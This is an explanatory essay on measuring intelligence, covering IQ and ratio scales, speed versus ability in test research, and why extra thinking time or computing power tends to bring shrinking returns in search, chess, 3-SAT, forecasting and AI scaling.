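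Even within chess, the ratio depends on what counts as one contest. If we ignore draws, a player with 10 to 1 odds of beating an opponent in a single game wins about 91% of games and nearly 98% of best-of-three matches, which is odds of 42 to 1. Counting matches instead of games therefore changes "ten times better" to "42 times better", even though neither player has improved.

### A finite gain that looks infinite

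Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, shows how much can depend on the choice of scale. He imagines a world that consists only of chess, where the best possible strategy gets an intelligence score, I, of 1. If programs improve steadily, so that the score is 0.5 at time 0.5 and approaches 1 at time 1, nothing dramatic happens on this scale. But if we report 1 ÷ (1 − I) instead, a score of 0.9 becomes 10, a score of 0.999999 becomes a million, and the reported intelligence goes to infinity as the programs approach perfect play. The programs' ranking and their games are the same on both scales.

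Odds stretch a scale in almost the same way. If the chance of success is P, the odds are P ÷ (1 − P), which is always one less than 1 ÷ (1 − P). A person who goes from solving one problem in a thousand to failing one in a thousand improves their odds about a million-fold, although their success rate can never exceed 100%.

Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, because adding 0.001 to a program's score makes it only slightly more intelligent, and because a program that scores 1 is 1,000 times more intelligent than one that scores 0.001, not infinitely more. The second reason assumes that ratios on his original scale are meaningful, which is the point at issue. He also concedes that a tiny difference between near-perfect competitors could decide which survives. The best scale depends on the use. For a student, 99% and 99.9999% are both excellent marks, but for the operator of a dangerous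 machine, a success rate of 99.9999% means 10,000 times fewer accidents than 99%. Anyone who reports a huge ratio of odds should also give the two success rates.

### IQs that triple, and people ten times smarter

Scott Alexander uses IQ as though it were a ratio scale in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). To explain how steady progress could seem sudden, he imagines an AI whose "effective IQ" starts at 0.1 and triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal publishes a paper about it. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, society is transformed. (Alexander does not define the term, and nothing in his example involves a deadline or an ordinary-speed person.)

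This arithmetic doesn't work on deviation IQ. The first tripling, from 0.1 to 0.3, is a change of 0.2 points, too small for any test to detect, while the one from 66 to 200 covers nearly nine standard deviations. The tripling also depends on the publisher's choice of average. In T scores, 66 and 200 become 27 and 117, which differ by more than a factor of four, and 5 and 15 both become negative.

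The example works better if the AI's odds of solving a given problem triple each year. But each tripling adds the same 1.1 units of Rasch ability. On a test where one standard deviation is one unit, that is 16.5 IQ points a year, so getting from 66 to 200 would take about eight years. A sudden transformation could still happen without a leap in the AI's score, for instance if some important job became possible only above a certain level. Alexander's broader point, that progress can be smooth on one measure and abrupt in its effects, doesn't depend on IQ.

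Later in the same post, an AI's IQ doubles every six months, from 200 to 800 in a year. Both scores are higher than anyone alive could get by rank, so 200 can only mean that the AI is more capable than any human, and 800 that it is much more capable still.

Another common suggestion is that "ten times smarter" should mean ten times rarer, so that someone at the 1-in-1,000 level is ten times smarter than someone at the 1-in-100 level. This definition is clear, but it measures how many people someone outperforms rather than by how much, and it gives strange results. The step from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 is about 11 IQ points, from 135 to 146, while the next tenfold step is only 9. A person of average IQ is at the 1-in-2 level, so someone a million times smarter would be at the 1-in-2-million level, with an IQ of about 173. Roughly 4,000 people alive today would meet that standard.

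### Reaction times and bits per second

Some psychologists have looked for a ratio scale of intelligence in the speed of simple mental tasks. Jensen proposed reaction time, because milliseconds have a true zero and are the same in every laboratory. In a typical task, a person rests a finger on a button in front of one, two, four or eight lights, and lifts it as soon as one comes on. Each doubling of the number of lights adds one bit of uncertainty about which will come on. In one experiment with 25 university students, the average reaction took 304 milliseconds with a single light and about 26 milliseconds longer for each extra bit.

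Jensen had some evidence that these times reflect something important. He cited a large study by Ian Deary and Geoff Der in which reaction times predicted age at death better than IQ did. Once the researchers controlled for reaction time, IQ was no longer a significant predictor. But the link with intelligence itself is modest. Sheppard and Vernon reviewed 172 studies in 2008 and found an average correlation of −0.24 between intelligence and the time people take on such tasks, so one accounts for only about 6% of the variance in the other.

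Bits per second would be another candidate. A tester could time people reading random letters aloud and count each letter as about 5 bits, the information needed to pick one letter from the alphabet. Someone who read three letters a second would score about 15 bits a second.

These are real ratio scales, and one person can read letters twice as fast as another, but the rates depend on the task. When Jensen's students had to lift a finger and then press a second button, they needed 26 extra milliseconds per bit, a rate of 38 bits a second. When they only had to lift the finger, they needed 18 milliseconds, a rate of 57 bits a second. Removing the button press raised their rate by half, but it can't have made them 50% more intelligent. Zheng and Meister estimated the rate of human thought in general at only 10 bits a second.

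Psychologists also had little practical reason to switch. As Jensen acknowledges, schools and employers want a test that predicts results, and for that purpose it doesn't matter whether the scores form a ratio scale. Haier wants a ratio scale to measure whether training raises intelligence, but he wrote in 2014 that none yet existed and that developing one was "a formidable challenge".

Reaction time would be a particularly poor way to compare the intelligence of people and machines. A light sensor that closes a circuit in a microsecond reacts about 300,000 times faster than Jensen's students did to a single light, but it can't solve any problem on an IQ test.

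## Does more thinking time raise a person's measured ability?

Extra time raises a person's score if the original limit was too short for them, and otherwise makes little difference. In one experiment, people scored 1.5 to 2 standard deviations higher on reasoning tests when they had 2.5 times as long, equivalent to 22 to 30 IQ points. But when researchers gave students 50% more time per question on experimental sections of the SAT, scores barely changed. Kyllonen and Zu review both results in *Use of Response Time for Measuring Cognitive Ability* (2016) and suggest that the SAT's usual limit already gave students enough time.

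Such a gain shows up as IQ points only if other people don't get the extra time. If a publisher gave everyone more time and normed the test again, the average would return to 100. With effective IQ, only the fast mind gets the extra time, so its effective IQ depends on how much that time can raise its performance.

### Level and speed

In *The Measurement of Intelligence* (1926), Edward Thorndike and his colleagues distinguished a person's level, or how hard a problem they can solve, from their speed, or how quickly they solve problems. Thurstone's *Ability, motivation, and speed* (1937) defined ability by level alone, as the difficulty of a task that a person would have an even chance of completing in infinite time. In the Rasch model, ability also equals difficulty when the chance of success is even, but Thurstone's definition adds the condition that time is unlimited.

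On this definition, speed doesn't affect ability. If Ana needs a minute for a problem and Ben needs a year, they are equally able as long as both would eventually solve it. A copy of Ben that thought a million times faster would have the same ability as Ben. Thurstone treated motivation similarly, as affecting how fast people work but not their ability.

Several experiments support the distinction. In 1945, Davidson and the psychologist John Carroll had students switch to a pencil of another colour when the time limit passed, and then finish the test. They compared each student's score at the time limit, final score and finishing time. Final scores and finishing times measured two separate things, and scores at the time limit were related to both. David Lohman later found that people's speed at simple figure-rotation problems did not predict whether they could solve complex ones.

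In another study that Kyllonen and Zu describe, people memorised pairs of words, seeing each pair for between half a second and eight seconds. People with larger vocabularies remembered more, but those who were quick at classifying words had an advantage only when they had half a second per pair.

### An equation for response time

Modern test theory gives each person one number for ability and another for speed. In a model by Wim van der Linden, which Tijmstra and Bolsinova (2018), in *On the Importance of the Speed-Ability Trade-Off*, use as their starting point, ability predicts whether an answer is right and speed predicts how long it takes:

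ln(response time) = time demand of the question − speed of the person + noise

Suppose a puzzle has a time demand of 3.69, the natural logarithm of 40. Someone with a speed of 0 typically takes 40 seconds, and someone with a speed of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, typically takes 20. The noise represents variation between good and bad moments. If the noise is as large as Tijmstra and Bolsinova assume in a simulation, about two-thirds of the slower person's times on such puzzles would fall between 29 and 55 seconds.

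As in the Rasch model, a fixed difference means a fixed ratio, but here the ratio is of times instead of odds. But speed in this model is only the pace at which someone gets through a test. A person may finish in half the time by skipping every check or by having a brain that runs twice as fast, and only the person with the faster brain has carried out the same thinking steps twice as fast.

*Intellectual Abilities and Problem-solving Behaviour* (Furneaux, 1973) brings together work from the 1950s in which the British psychologist W. D. Furneaux compared the difficulty of problems with the time people took to solve them correctly. The times rose more and more steeply as the problems became harder, but their logarithms rose in a roughly straight line, and the lines for different people were parallel.

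A straight line means that each equal step in difficulty multiplies the solution time by the same amount. If one step doubles it, a person who needs one minute for a problem needs two, four and eight minutes for the next three steps. Parallel lines mean that a quick person takes the same fraction of a slow person's time on both easy and hard problems. In this example, someone twice as fast could therefore solve problems one step harder in the same time.

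This makes speed look much more valuable than it does under Thurstone's definition. However, Furneaux's lines describe only problems that people solved, so they don't show how long someone would need for a problem they failed, or whether any amount of time would have been enough. People also fail by making mistakes or giving up. *Individual Differences in Speed, Accuracy and Persistence* (White, 1973), a chapter in the same book, has a mathematical model that includes all three traits.

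### The speed-ability trade-off

Most people can work faster if they accept more mistakes. Tijmstra and Bolsinova describe this with a curve for each person that plots their effective ability, the ability they show at a given speed. The curve rises as the person slows down, then levels off at their power limit, beyond which more time doesn't help. Measuring ability in Thurstone's sense therefore doesn't require infinite time. The person only needs to work slowly enough to reach that limit.

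Because of this trade-off, a score depends partly on how people manage their time. In an example from Tijmstra and Bolsinova, three people with identical curves take a 20-question test. One paces herself and finishes on time. The other two spend 90% of the time on the first nine questions. One of them then rushes through the last eleven, while the other answers one more and leaves ten blank. Their scores will probably differ, although all three are equally able at any given speed.

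Lohman measured such curves by asking people to compare rotated shapes under different deadlines. The chance of a right answer stayed at the level of guessing for a short delay, then rose quickly, then flattened out. Leaving guesses aside, a formula with this shape is

chance of success = ceiling × (1 − e^(−rate × (time − delay)))

The table uses invented numbers to show what doubling a person's speed would do. The ordinary person has a ceiling of 80%, a delay of two seconds and a rate of 0.5 per second. Thinking twice as fast halves the delay and doubles the rate, but leaves the ceiling at 80%.

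| Time allowed | Ordinary speed | Twice the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 51% | 76% |
| 8 seconds | 76% | 80% |
| 16 seconds | 80% | 80% |

The faster person does as well in four seconds as the ordinary person does in eight, and by 16 seconds the advantage is gone. In Lohman's data, less able people had lower ceilings, especially when the shapes needed more rotation, so extra time did not let them catch up. This is good evidence for a power limit on a task that takes seconds, but it doesn't show that someone who spends a month on a hard problem will reach a similar ceiling.

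Before the curve flattens, extra time can raise measured ability a great deal. Tijmstra and Bolsinova estimate that ability falls by 3.3 units for each unit increase in log speed, based on experiments by Frank Goldhammer and colleagues on simple tasks with strict time limits. Working at half the pace would then add 2.3 units, which in the Rasch model multiplies the odds of success by about ten. They think the effect may be half as strong on ordinary tests, in which case halving the pace would roughly triple the odds. Their simulation treats this part of the curve as a straight line, but the slowest person in it works only 1.6 times more slowly than the test requires, so it doesn't support extending the line much further.

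People's ranking can also change with the time allowed. Ana might score higher than Ben on a test with a ten-second deadline and lower on one with a ten-minute deadline, if her curve flattens early at a low limit and his keeps rising.

Ivailo Partchev and colleagues showed that the deadline changes what a test measures. They gave people up to three minutes for each question in a test of verbal analogies, then rescored the results as if the deadlines had been shorter, counting any later answer as wrong. The scores mostly reflected how fast people were at the shortest deadlines, but increasingly reflected how many questions they could solve as the deadlines got longer. People's speed was almost unrelated to how many questions they could solve.

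Ordinary time limits don't change people's rankings much. In the experiment that allowed 2.5 times as long, scores on the timed and untimed reasoning tests correlated at 0.64, or 0.93 after a correction for the tests' unreliability.

### Eighteen puzzles, with and without a clock

In *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?*, Gonthier (2023) directly tested the effect of a time limit on Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of figures with one missing, and the test-taker chooses which of eight options completes the pattern. Gonthier quotes the objection that timing this test is like measuring how high people can jump by giving them a few minutes and making them start at the lowest bar.

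In the experiment, 295 students at a French university attempted 18 of the puzzles, in order of increasing difficulty. Gonthier randomly assigned each student to have unlimited time, 20 minutes or 10 minutes. Earlier data showed that 20 minutes was enough for almost everyone, while 10 minutes was enough for fewer than half.

| | Unlimited | 20 minutes | 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number correct | 10.47 | 9.22 | 8.52 |
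| Average minutes used | 11.9 | 10.1 | 8.0 |
| Average confidence in answers | 63% | 56% | 52% |
| Puzzles not reached | None | 0.2% | 2.2% |

Accuracy was 0.35 standard deviations lower with the 20-minute limit than with unlimited time, and 0.59 lower with the 10-minute limit. If these students' scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, as IQ scores usually do, the losses would be about 5 and 9 points. The difference in accuracy between the two time limits was small enough to be due to chance.

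Lack of time can't explain most of this. Students with 20 minutes used only half their time on average, and even those with 10 minutes finished with a fifth of theirs left. They also hurried from the start, averaging 21 seconds on the first and easiest puzzle with either limit, compared with 30 seconds for students without one. They couldn't know how long the later puzzles would take, so they may have been saving time they turned out not to need.

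The limit also changed how the students worked. When Gonthier compared answers that had taken equally long, those given under time pressure were still less accurate. Students under the 10-minute limit said they relied less on working out the missing figure before looking at the options. Gonthier suggests that they settled for an answer sooner, considered less of the information or guessed more often, and that anxiety, which the study did not measure, may have played a part. The 0.59 standard deviations therefore reflect both the visible countdown and the lost time, and overstate the effect of the lost time alone.

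The students with unlimited time did not show their full ability either. They stopped after about 12 minutes on average with more than seven of the 18 puzzles wrong, although one person continued for half an hour. They spent 73 seconds on the second-to-last puzzle but only 45 on the last, probably because they were giving up. Thurstone's definition requires people to keep trying for as long as it helps, but Gonthier's students were free to leave. The experiment shows that mild time pressure lowers scores, but it does not show how many more puzzles the students could have solved in a day.

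### Able people are slower on hard problems

*Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing* (Schirner, Deco and Ritter, 2023) examined the results of 1,176 people on a 24-question matrix test with no time limit. Higher scorers gave correct answers faster than lower scorers on the first eight questions, which were the easiest, but took longer to give correct answers on the other sixteen. This suggests that intelligence isn't mainly speed, because if it were, higher scorers should have been faster on every question.

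Cheyette and Piantadosi (2024), in *Response to Difficulty Drives Variation in IQ Test Performance*, argue that willingness to spend time on hard puzzles explains much of what Raven's matrices measure. They recruited 300 people online to take the test with a 40-minute limit and analysed the results of 276. The top quarter of scorers spent about three times as long on the hard puzzles as the bottom quarter. Differences in how people responded to difficulty accounted for 42% of the variation in scores, while their general pace explained almost none of it. Only 4% ran out of time, so few of the low scorers could have been held back by the limit.

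David Thissen's 1983 analysis, which built on Furneaux's work, found a correlation of 0.94 between ability and slowness on Raven's matrices. But the relationship depends on the test. The correlation was 0.68 for verbal analogies and about zero for a spatial test that used clocks.

Cheyette and Piantadosi conclude that Raven's scores partly reflect effort, and that time spent on a task is not what anyone means by intelligence. They also cite a review in which paying people for good results raised their IQ scores, by about 15 points in the best cases. This increase fits Thurstone's view of motivation if unpaid people stop before reaching their limit.

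But making progress on a puzzle could also lead people to spend longer on it, since someone who has worked out half the pattern has more reason to continue than someone with no idea. Cheyette and Piantadosi accept that people may give up on puzzles they judge to be beyond them, and their study did not require anyone to keep working longer. Gonthier's experiment gives some reason to doubt that the extra time matters as much as they think. The 10-minute limit reduced the time able students spent on hard puzzles more than it reduced other students' time, but the able students' accuracy fell no more than the others' did.

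### Is speed the basis of intelligence?

Jensen, who proposed reaction time as a ratio scale, thought that mental speed could reflect basic properties of the nervous system and underlie general intelligence. Speed could affect intelligence through working memory, which holds a small amount of information while a person uses it. This information fades within seconds, so a faster thinker can combine more of it before it is lost. Faster thinkers could then solve harder problems than slower ones, even if both had unlimited time. Buckhalt (1989) traces the speed subtest in the British Ability Scales partly to the theories of Furneaux and Hans Eysenck.

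The evidence for this view is the modest correlation that Sheppard and Vernon found between intelligence and speed on simple tasks. Rabbitt (1996), in *Intelligence is not just mental speed*, notes that simple tests of memory and learning correlate with intelligence equally well, and so sees no reason to treat speed as more than one of many things a hard problem requires.

Time limits also account for part of the correlation. Most intelligence tests have them, so people who are quick at everything reach more of the questions. In Oliver Wilhelm and Ralf Schulze's experiment, which allowed 2.5 times as long, mental speed correlated at 0.49 with timed reasoning but only 0.34 with untimed reasoning.

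Borter, Schlegel and Troche (2023), in *How Speededness of a Reasoning Test and the Complexity of Mental Speed*, separated the two effects statistically. They gave 200 people a reasoning test with limits of three or four minutes per part. They also gave them a task like Jensen's, with one, two or four boxes on the screen, in which people pressed the key matching the box where a plus sign appeared. Reaction time and reasoning correlated at −0.42, so faster people tended to reason better. After the researchers removed the effect of running out of time, which mostly affects the last questions of each part, the correlation was −0.32.

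They then split reaction time into a basic component, the time to notice a signal and press a key, which was the same however many boxes there were, and a component that grew with the number of boxes. The basic component was almost unrelated to reasoning (−0.07), but people who were faster on it were hurt less by the time limit. The component that grew with the number of boxes correlated with reasoning at −0.48, meaning that people who reasoned well tended to be slowed less by extra boxes.

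These results weaken Jensen's argument without refuting it, because it depends on a link between speed and reasoning on untimed tests, and one remains. But a correlation doesn't show that speed causes better reasoning. Schirner and colleagues point out that gains from training processing speed don't carry over to unpractised tasks. An efficient way of handling several choices could instead make a person both faster and better at reasoning. Even if speed is valuable because memories fade, it would not help a brain in which every process ran faster by the same factor, since its memories would fade faster too.

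The Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, a widely used classification of mental abilities, lists several speed abilities alongside reasoning. Much of its support comes from Carroll's reanalysis of 461 sets of test results from 1925 to 1987. He placed general intelligence at the top, then eight broad abilities, then more than sixty narrow ones. Three of the eight broad abilities concern speed: reacting and making simple decisions, getting through easy clerical tasks, and retrieving words or ideas from memory. Fluid reasoning, which Raven's matrices test, is a separate broad ability. Carroll concluded that general intelligence is chiefly a matter of level, meaning how difficult a task a person can do, rather than speed.

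Gonthier describes the speed of solving hard problems as a mixture of reasoning and one or more kinds of speed, which also depends on personality and on how careful a person chooses to be. It therefore doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. Some subtests of the Wechsler IQ tests give bonus points for quick answers, so a person who became faster without reasoning any better could still gain a few IQ points.

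## Why does extra thinking so often bring shrinking returns?

Extra thinking often brings shrinking returns because many problems get harder by multiplication. If each further step of difficulty doubles the work, a mind that thinks a million times as fast can manage only about twenty more steps in the same time. Furneaux found this pattern in the time people took to solve test problems, and computer scientists find it in many kinds of search. If each step multiplies the work by b, then

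extra steps = log(speed factor) ÷ log(b)

The value of b depends on the method as well as the problem, so a better method can help more than a large speed-up. On some tasks the work doesn't multiply, so a mind a million times faster gets a million times as much done.

### What a million-fold speed-up adds to a search

Suppose a safe has 40 on-off switches and opens at only one setting. There are 2^40 settings, or about 1.1 trillion, so a thief who tries one a second needs up to 35,000 years. A thief a million times faster needs less than 13 days. But if the manufacturer adds 20 switches, the fast thief needs up to 36,500 years. The millionfold speed-up only makes up for 20 extra switches, because 2^20 is about a million.

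This is a blind search, in which a wrong setting gives no hint about the right one. If the safe clicked whenever a switch moved to its correct position, that would help an ordinary thief far more than thinking a million times faster. The thief could set the switches one at a time and open the safe in 40 seconds, and twenty more switches would add only 20 seconds.

The work multiplies in a similar way when a chess program looks ahead. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives the example of a game with ten possible moves a turn, where looking four turns ahead means considering 10,000 positions and looking six turns ahead means considering a million. A chess position has about 35 legal moves, so each further half-move (one player's turn) multiplies the work by 35. A million-fold speed-up therefore adds only 3.9 half-moves, or about two moves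 by each side.

A program can do better by pruning, which means skipping moves that can't affect its choice. Once it finds one reply that ruins a move, it doesn't need to examine the others. If it always examined the best moves first, each half-move would multiply the work by only the square root of 35, about 5.9, and a million-fold speed-up would add nearly eight half-moves.

Modern programs search even deeper. In *Doubling of time control*, a thread on a computer chess forum, doubling the thinking time of the program Komodo 9.3 raised its average search depth from 28.0 to 29.9 half-moves. If that rate held, a million-fold speed-up, or about twenty doublings, would add about 38 half-moves. Komodo reaches these depths by searching most moves only shallowly, so it can miss a good move that a full search would find.

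A program gets none of these benefits if it doesn't use the extra time. Alan Turing wrote a chess algorithm that people had to carry out by hand, taking 15 to 30 minutes a move. According to Thompson and colleagues, a computer in 2017 could calculate a move in under five milliseconds, which is at least 180,000 times faster. But the algorithm still looks only two moves ahead, so it plays the same chess.

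The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a measure of complexity that applies the arithmetic of search to problems of almost any kind. Take every program that could produce a given answer, and add its length in bits to the logarithm, to base 2, of the number of steps it runs for. The answer's complexity is the lowest total:

complexity = program length + log₂(running time)

If the best program is 100 bits long and runs for a trillion steps, the complexity is 100 + 40 = 140. Levin also described a search that runs all possible programs side by side, halving a program's share of the time for each extra bit of length. It finds the answer after roughly 2^complexity steps, so each extra bit of complexity doubles the work, and a million-fold speed-up adds only 20 bits. With that small gain, the search could find a program that runs a million times longer, or one that is 20 bits longer, which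 is less than three characters of text. But Levin's search starts with no knowledge of the problem, whereas a mind that has learned which ideas tend to work can ignore most of the possible programs.

### How much depends on the method

The table shows the largest problem a computer could solve in a trillion steps, and in a million times as many, depending on how the number of steps grows with the problem's size, n.

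| Steps needed | Largest n with a trillion steps | Largest n with a million times more |
|---|---|---|
| n | 1 trillion | 1 million trillion |
| n³ | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2^√n | 1,590 | 3,570 |
| 1.307^n | 103 | 155 |
| 2^n | 40 | 60 |

If solving a problem of size n takes 2^n steps, the speed-up adds 20 to the largest n the computer can handle, whatever its starting point. If it takes 2^√n steps, the speed-up adds 20 to the square root of n, so the gain in n grows with the starting point. That gain is about 2,000 here, but would be about 4,400 for a computer that could already solve problems of size 10,000.

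3-SAT shows how hard it can be to tell which row a task belongs in. The task is to decide whether some setting of n on-off switches satisfies every condition in a list. Each condition names three switches and a wanted position for each, and it is met if at least one of the three is in its wanted position. Trying every setting takes about 2^n steps. For years the best algorithms took about 1.307^n, so each extra switch still multiplied the work, but by about 1.3 instead of 2.

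In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that for some constant c above zero, no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT problem with n variables in 2^(cn) steps. If it is true, there is a permanent limit on how many extra variables a million-fold speed-up can handle.

OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted ETH in October 2026 with an algorithm found by AI. OpenAI released its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, as UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the new running time as 2 to the power of roughly

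n × log(log n) ÷ √(log n)

This exponent grows more slowly than n, so each extra switch eventually multiplies the work by less and less, and the number of switches that a million-fold speed-up adds has no upper limit. But the improvement is extremely slow. For a million switches, the formula divides the old exponent by only about 1.03, if we use base-2 logarithms and ignore constant factors.

The constant factors make the new algorithms useless in practice. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated how large a problem must be before Anthropic's algorithm, which counts all the solutions, is faster than older ones. Even after improvements to the algorithm, and with only as many conditions as switches, the problem would need about 2^420 conditions (around 10^126), far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

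A weaker hypothesis from 1990 survives, and it would still rule out solving 3-SAT in 2^√n steps. Brunner and colleagues show that many results that depended on ETH hold under this hypothesis with slightly smaller exponents. Some tasks have algorithms that take roughly 2^√n steps, such as finding a round trip through every town on a map whose roads never cross. If the weaker hypothesis is true, no algorithm can do much better.

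These hypotheses also concern the worst cases. Vassilevska Williams and Williams (2024), in *Some Improved SAT Algorithms*, note that programs often solve such problems very efficiently in practice, although some real examples still take exponential time. Ryan Williams had long doubted ETH in public and felt "vindicated" by its refutation, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). His doubts were reasonable because people had failed to find a faster method but had never proved that none existed. Any claim that a very fast mind would gain only twenty steps calls for the same caution. It is true of blind search, but a fast mind could spend some of its time looking for a better method.

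### Long lists and lucky ideas

For some tasks, the work grows only in proportion to the size of the task. Checking a list of names for errors takes twice as long if the list is twice as long, so someone who works a million times faster can check a million times as many names in the same time. Many useful jobs are like this, including proofreading, translation and routine calculation, though the extra speed doesn't improve the quality of each page.

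Independent tries are a mixed case. If one try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N tries is

1 − (1 − p)^N

The chance of finding an idea at first grows almost in proportion to the number of tries, and it levels off only when success is likely. An idea that comes on average once in a million tries has a 63% chance of turning up in a million tries and is almost certain to turn up in ten million. If the idea comes only once in a billion tries, a million tries give it a 0.1% chance, and no number of tries will produce an idea that is impossible for the thinker.

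The formula assumes that the tries are independent. More tries don't help a thinker who makes the same mistake every time, and they help little if the thinker can't recognise the one good idea among a million bad ones.

A collection of problems can bring logarithmic returns even when the chance of solving each one rises in proportion to the number of tries. Suppose a field has ten open problems that take about ten tries each, ten that take about 100, ten that take about 1,000, and so on. A researcher who makes ten times as many tries can expect to solve about ten more problems, because the easy ones are soon solved and each new group takes ten times as many tries as the last. One who makes a million times as many can expect to solve about 60 more. Real fields are messier, but if their problems vary this widely in difficulty, we should expect shrinking returns.

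### Chess strength and thinking time

Chess has some of the best evidence on extra thinking, because programs can play thousands of games under exactly controlled time limits. rebel13.nl's *time odds matches* (2021) pitted chess programs against copies of themselves that had twice as long to think. The table gives the gains in Elo points for five of the eleven programs, with average thinking times per move.

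| Program | Approximate rating | 1 to 2 seconds | 2 to 4 seconds | 4 to 8 seconds | 8 to 16 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 14 | 3,700 | 38 | 35 | 15 | 24 |
| Komodo Dragon 2.5 | 3,650 | 52 | 43 | 35 | 24 |
| Stockfish 11 | 3,500 | 88 | 81 | 74 | 54 |
| Wasp 1.02 | 2,900 | 120 | 106 | 89 | 71 |
| Fruit 2.1 | 2,700 | 121 | 114 | 124 | 112 |

Fruit, the weakest of the five, gained nearly the same amount from each doubling of thinking time, as we would expect if each step of strength multiplies the work by a constant. For the stronger programs, even the gain from each doubling shrank. With sixteen times as long to think, Fruit gained about 470 points, but Stockfish 14 gained only about 110.

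Extra thinking probably brings shrinking returns in chess because the best programs are close to the limit of what the game allows. In the match between eight and sixteen seconds, 89% of Stockfish 14's games were draws, so the copy with more time had few chances to show that it was better. In the forum thread *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, Blass recalls that doubling a program's speed used to add about 70 Elo points and says it now adds almost none for the top programs. Blass suspects that the gains might be larger if the rules did not allow draws. If so, part of the shrinkage comes from chess rather than from thinking itself.

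Thompson and colleagues collected data on 31 chess programs over a longer period, from 1957 to 2019. Each tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 242 Elo points, or about 73 per doubling. In Go, the gain was 246 points per tenfold increase. The newer chess programs also had better algorithms, so their gains may not be due to computing power alone. However, Deep Blue's designers had independently expected about 200 points from a tenfold increase in speed.

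If the chess figure held all the way, a million times the computing power would add 1,452 Elo points, which means odds of about 4,300 to 1. Whether that is a small return depends on the scale, because each tenfold increase in computing adds the same number of Elo points but multiplies the odds by about four. Returns shrink on either scale, but much more slowly in odds.

### Training compared with thinking

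A program can use extra computation while it learns or while it plays. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) compared the two in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 neural networks of different sizes on boards from three-by-three to nine-by-nine, using AlphaZero, a method in which a network learns a game by playing against itself.

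In Hex, strength rose by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in training between random play and perfect play. Each such rise multiplies the odds of winning by almost 18, so returns were growing when measured by those odds. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that other researchers found a similar pattern in Connect Four and Pentago. In Hex, the rise stopped at perfect play, where more training could not help.

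A network with twice as much training as its opponent won about two-thirds of the games. Jones compares this to a game in which each player draws random numbers, one for each unit of computation, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins two-thirds of the time, since each draw is equally likely to be the highest. Perhaps stronger networks have more strategies to choose from, though Jones accepts that the similarity between the two results could be a coincidence.

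Jones then varied how many positions a trained network could examine before each move, from one to 512. More search made a network stronger, but the gains eventually levelled off, much as people's scores do at their power limit. Jones had expected search to take much less computation than training, but a network with a tenth of the training needed about 15 times as much search to reach the same strength. At that rate, a million-fold increase in search would replace a 126,000-fold increase in training, but Jones tested only a 512-fold range of search, so the results don't justify extending the rule that far.

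Language models that reason before they answer have also gained from extra thinking. In 2024 OpenAI reported that its o1 model solved 74% of the problems in a mathematics competition with one attempt at each, 83% when the most common answer from 64 attempts was used, and 93% when a separate scoring program chose among 1,000 attempts. Using 1,000 attempts instead of one multiplied the odds of success by about five. Independent attempts could have raised the odds much more, but the model probably tended to fail repeatedly on the same hard problems.

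### Weather, proteins and oil

Thompson and colleagues found the same pattern outside games. In temperature forecasts by the US weather agency NOAA, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with an error about a third of a degree Fahrenheit smaller. The error in three-day forecasts fell from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017, while the agency's computing power grew almost a trillion-fold between 1956 and 2017.

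A weather-forecasting program divides the atmosphere into blocks and calculates how each affects its neighbours. Halving the length, width and height of the blocks takes eight times the computation, so a million times the computation allows blocks a hundred times smaller in each direction. If the trend continues, this reduces the error by only about two degrees. Small errors in the starting measurements grow as the forecast runs forward, and smaller blocks don't remove them.

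The trend can't continue forever. If the straight line held, a billion-fold increase from 2017 would bring the error to zero, which no forecast based on imperfect measurements can reach. Predictions of protein shapes gained 6.7 points out of 100 for each tenfold increase, but that estimate came from only five systems, and the best already scored 92.

Returns can also shrink because the easier problems run out, as in oil exploration. At BP, a tenfold increase in computing was associated with a rise of 43 percentage points in the share of exploratory offshore wells that found oil. But with computing held constant, that share fell by 14 points a year as companies used up the easier sites. By these figures, BP had to roughly double its computing power every year to keep its success rate the same. Usable data came from only one company, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

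### Is intelligence the logarithm of compute?

Some people go further and argue that intelligence itself is the logarithm of compute. A 2026 version of this argument uses effective compute, which is the computation used to train a model, adjusted upwards for improvements in algorithms. As effective compute grows, an AI's success rate on a typical benchmark follows an S-shaped curve, rising from 10% to 90% with about a tenfold increase in compute. The chance that a person answers a given IQ question correctly follows a similar curve across people of increasing IQ, and the rise from 10% to 90% typically takes about 50 IQ points. If the two curves measure the same thing, ten times the effective compute is worth about 50 points.

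The 50 points fit the Rasch model fairly well. Going from 10% to 90% is a change of 4.4 units of Rasch ability, which is 66 IQ points if people's abilities have a standard deviation of one unit and 33 if it is two. But the number of IQ points per tenfold increase is very uncertain, and the argument is consistent with anything from 25 to 100. AI models' scores on one unpublished IQ-style test rose even more slowly, from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 in mid-2026, or 15 to 20 points a year, while effective compute grew roughly tenfold a year. The test may understate their progress, because some kinds of question are much easier for AI models than for people and others are much harder.

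At 50 points per tenfold increase, going from an IQ of 100 to 1,000 would take 18 such increases. Better chips can supply perhaps five of these before they reach a physical limit on how little heat a computation can produce. Better algorithms might supply another five, though this is a guess, and the other eight would have to come from more chips and more power. A civilisation that used the Sun's entire output might have 25 tenfold increases beyond today's AI chips, which would add 1,000 to 1,500 points. By this argument, allowing for better algorithms, the highest IQ anyone could build in the solar system is about 2,000.

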